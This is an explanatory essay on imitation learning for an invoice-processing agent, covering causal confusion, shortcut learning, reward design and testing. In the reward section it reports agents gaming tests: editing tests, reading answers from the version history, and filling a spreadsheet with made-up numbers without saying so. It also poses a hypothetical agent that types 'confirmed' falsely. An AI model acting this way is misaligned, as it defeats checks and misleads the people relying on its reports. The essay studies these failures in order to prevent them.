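Even with perfect marks, an agent can learn the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can match the recorded braking very well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until someone brakes. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

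De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games, by also showing the policy the demonstrator's previous action. With this extra information, policies needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted unseen recordings better but played worse. An earlier driving experiment, which they cite, showed the same pattern. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but it got about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. So a developer can't detect the problem by checking how well the agent predicts recordings kept back from training.

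Their remedy starts from a list of *n* things the agent can see, each of which may or may not influence the expert. This gives 2*ⁿ* possible explanations. One network learns all of them together, because training hides a random selection of the *n* things each time:

π*_G*(*X*) = *f*(*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*)

The list *X* describes the situation, and *G* is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some entries of *X* and blanks out the others. The developer then looks for the right *G* by either running the policies to see which ones score well or asking the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

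On the two simplest tasks, both approaches found the true causes. Running the policies took only tens of attempts. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert supplies the right action for situations the agent reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the Atari games, running the policies helped but asking the expert didn't. The researchers suspect this is because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

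Asking the clerk shows which cues affect her behaviour, including any she has no good reason to use, such as a distrust of round totals. Running the agent in the practice system shows which cues improve the result, as long as the score measures the right thing.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the situation in which each demonstration begins. Their method needs neither a score nor an expert's answers, and they prove that under certain assumptions it never hides anything that influences the expert. They applied it to two simple control problems. There is still no general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of the problem, each with its own fix, and notes that no fix has been shown to work on another form.

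Leaving a habit out of the loss can create this kind of confusion. Suppose the clerk puts a yellow flag on an invoice just before she calls the supplier. The developer marks the flag as a personal habit and leaves that step out of the loss. But the flag is still on the screen in every recording of a call, so the agent may learn to call only when it sees a flag. It would then never call, because it never learned to set the flag.

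The developer should therefore remove the flag from the recorded screens too, or record some calls without it. The mistakes in *SWE-Lego* are different, because an agent will make its own mistakes and needs to see mistakes in context to learn how to recover.

### Shortcuts in robots and on screens

Larger models have the same weakness. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) define a shortcut as reliance on an irrelevant feature that happened to accompany the task during training. They trained a robot arm on one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second position. When they put the camera in the first position and asked for the second object, the robot tended to ignore the instruction and go for the first object.

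| Training data | Tendency to take the shortcut | Success in new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from its own position | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| With computer-generated views from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Xing and colleagues also calculate how strong the misleading link is when two sets of recordings have nothing in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, its strength is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the variety of tasks and camera positions within each set, measured in bits and added across the two sets. If each set has one task and one position, *C* is 0 and the strength is 1. If each set has eight tasks and eight positions, with every pairing equally common, *C* is 12 and the strength falls to 0.25.

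Adding variety to the demonstrations makes things worse when each variation appears with only one task. In a simulation, raising the number of camera positions from two to ten, with a separate position for each task, cut one model's success in new combinations to zero. The same problem would arise in the invoice office if one clerk recorded all the foreign invoices and another all the domestic ones, because the agent could then choose its routine from the look of the clerk's desktop. Adding a third clerk who handled only building firms would create another link between desktop and type of invoice. Having each clerk record a few foreign invoices would weaken the existing link.

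Models that operate computers can depend on the layout of the screen. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three related models on 390 steps from recorded web tasks, changing one thing at a time. Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 percentage points when the instruction described where a button was, such as "the button above X", instead of naming it. Zooming the page out to 70% lowered accuracy by another 3 to 8 points. Shuffling the buttons and restyling the page barely changed average accuracy, but for instructions that described a location, about one in five results changed between right and wrong. The models were small, and current ones are much more capable, but the test's design is still useful.

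### Having people mark the cue

Instead of leaving the robot to work out what matters, a demonstrator can point it out. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, had people attach small markers to the relevant objects and name them aloud during the demonstration. Software then blacks out the rest of the camera image. One network, *f*, learns to extract useful features from the blacked-out image *y*′. A second network, *c*, learns to extract the same features from the full image *y* by reducing

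‖*f*(*x*, *y*′) − *c*(*x*, *y*)‖²

where *x* is the position of the robot's own joints. After training, the robot uses the second network and needs no markers.

In a simulation, the robot learned with markers to pick up a red block from the left and right sides of a table. After 120 demonstrations, it could almost always pick up the block from the middle too. Plain behavioural cloning and four other methods did so less than 20% of the time. The markers may not explain the whole difference, because the robot also trained on extra images labelled with the block's position, which plain cloning did not use. In another study, ten university students each had five minutes to teach a real robot with markers and speech and five minutes to teach it by demonstration alone. Attaching the markers took some of the time available for demonstrations, but the robot still learned significantly better with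 markers and speech.

The clerk could highlight the account number and the letterhead in her recordings in the same way. Dai and colleagues assume that people know what they are responding to, which is doubtful when they act out of habit. If the letterhead worried her but she highlights only the account number, the software will black out the letterhead. It's safer to black out only what other evidence has shown to be irrelevant.

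### How agents and people do the same work

An agent may not need the clerk's clicks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 skilled freelancers with four agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three people and all four agents did each task. A language model divided the recordings into named steps, such as cleaning the data or making the slides, and matched the people's steps with the agents' steps.

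At this level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. People carried out the steps in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even for design. One level down, the agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also wrote code, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't.

This suggests that the broad steps depend on the task and the fine ones on the tool. A developer could then mark "confirm the payee" as a step to keep and treat the clicks that open the supplier's file as one way of doing it. But the agreement on broad steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from what people have written about their work and may have picked up the same customs.

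Some purposes also depend on the tool. The researchers observed that people who build something on the screen can see whether it is right as they go, while those who write code have to open the result to check it. Similarly, the clerk sees the letterhead whenever she opens an invoice to read the account number. An agent that reads the number straight from a data file never sees the letterhead, so it misses a check that nobody listed as a step. Before letting an agent work differently, the developer should ask what the clerk would have noticed along the way.

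Other steps may exist because of human limits. People in the study often went back to the instructions during long tasks, possibly because they couldn't remember all the details. An agent with the instructions in its context may not need to reread them, although the researchers point out that rereading can also prevent false assumptions.

The agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points lower. These were 2025 agents, so their failure rates are out of date. Human recordings helped in at least one case. An agent that had failed to extract numbers from pictures of bills succeeded after the researchers described to it how a person had worked through the bills one at a time.

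### Rewarding the finished result

A developer can keep an agent from copying habits by training it with reinforcement learning and rewarding only the result. An agent rewarded for paying the right supplier gets no extra reward for typing anyone's initials, and it can find methods that no clerk uses.

The *GUI-Perturbed* tests give some support for this. On instructions that described a button's location, the base model was right 45.0% of the time. A version trained further, largely on examples of computer use, scored 35.0%, although it had improved at finding buttons by name. A third model, trained from the second with a reward for correct clicks, scored 65.8%. The models differed in their training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gain. Clicks are also easy to score, because each one either lands on the right button or doesn't.

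For longer work, the score usually leaves something out. Suppose the agent earns one point for paying the right supplier and loses 0.01 points for each minute it takes. A three-minute call to check changed bank details loses 0.03 points. If one in 36 invoices with changed details is forged, the call saves 1/36 ≈ 0.028 points on average, so the agent scores slightly higher by never calling. If the agent loses 100 points for paying a thief, the call saves about 2.8 points on average, and the agent should learn to make it. But if the practice invoices include no forgeries, calling only lowers the score, however large the penalty.

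Tao and colleagues found agents taking advantage of such gaps. The model making their recordings sometimes looked up the answer in the project's version history instead of fixing the bug, and sometimes passed the tests by editing them. Removing recordings with faults like these raised their small model's success rate from 40.4% to 41.0%, even though it left fewer training examples. Their larger model scored 57.6% when it had access to the version history and 52.6% when it didn't, so a score based only on passing tests overstated its ability by five points.

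Wang, Shao and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills and filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers, without mentioning the problem. They suggest that rewarding agents only for producing a final output may encourage this, but they didn't test the explanation. They also found that two of the three people who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent designed it for laptops only. The instructions didn't require phone and tablet versions, so a reward based on the instructions wouldn't have covered them, though an employer might well expect them.

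A reward for the result also gives every step in a run the same credit. *SWE-MeM* (2026) notes that this can punish good steps in a failed run and reward bad ones in a successful run. It too marks individual steps, so that a faulty command in a successful run earns no credit.

For the clerk's work, it makes sense to combine the methods. The agent can learn first from her marked recordings and then from practice, with a reward that covers each function on the map of the work as well as the final payment. It should earn credit for confirming a new account by any reliable means, but only if the supplier actually replies, because an agent could otherwise learn to type "confirmed" without asking anyone.

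### Testing the trained agent

The developer can now test the agent on the practice cases that showed whether the clerk acted from habit. The developer gives the agent the same invoice before and after a change and compares the two runs. Comparing individual cases matters because an average can stay the same while many results change, as with the shuffled buttons.

| Change | Habit kept | Constraint broken | Purposeful step lost |
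|---|---|---|---|
| The "Save" window has a new layout | Types the clerk's initials | Marks an approval as hers when she never saw it | Doesn't save the file where colleagues can find it |
| The bank's deadline moves from three to five | Still releases payments at three | Pays a supplier after the due date | Leaves no time to recall a mistake |
| The second approver is away for a day | Splits a large payment | Pays without a second approval | Doesn't ask a deputy or warn the supplier of a delay |
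| A new supplier changes its bank details, and nobody has flagged the invoice | Waits for a yellow flag | Pays before anyone has confirmed the account | Doesn't call, or calls the number on the invoice |
| Invoices arrive as data instead of pages | Opens a page just to copy the total into a spreadsheet | Keeps no record that an auditor can read | Never looks at the letterhead |

The developer counts each kind of failure separately and divides the count by the number of chances the agent had to fail in that way. Suppose the agent types initials on 2 of 200 invoices, splits none of 40 large payments and pays 6 of 60 changed accounts without confirming them. The 10% failure rate on changed accounts would be easy to miss in the combined rate, which is 8 failures in 300 chances, or under 3%.

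If the agent confirms all 60 changed accounts, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. Staged cases make this possible, since the office would need more than eight years to receive 300 real invoices with changed details.

To trace a failure, the developer can run the same cases with two other agents, one built on the same model without any of the clerk's recordings and one trained on the recordings without marks. If only the unmarked agent types initials, the marks are working. If all three split large payments, the problem didn't start with the clerk, and changing her recordings won't fix it. If the marked agent is the only one that never telephones, the developer has probably removed something the agent needed, or left a yellow flag on the screen. After correcting the training, the developer needs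 to test the agent on new cases, because an agent adjusted until it passes the old ones may have learned only those.
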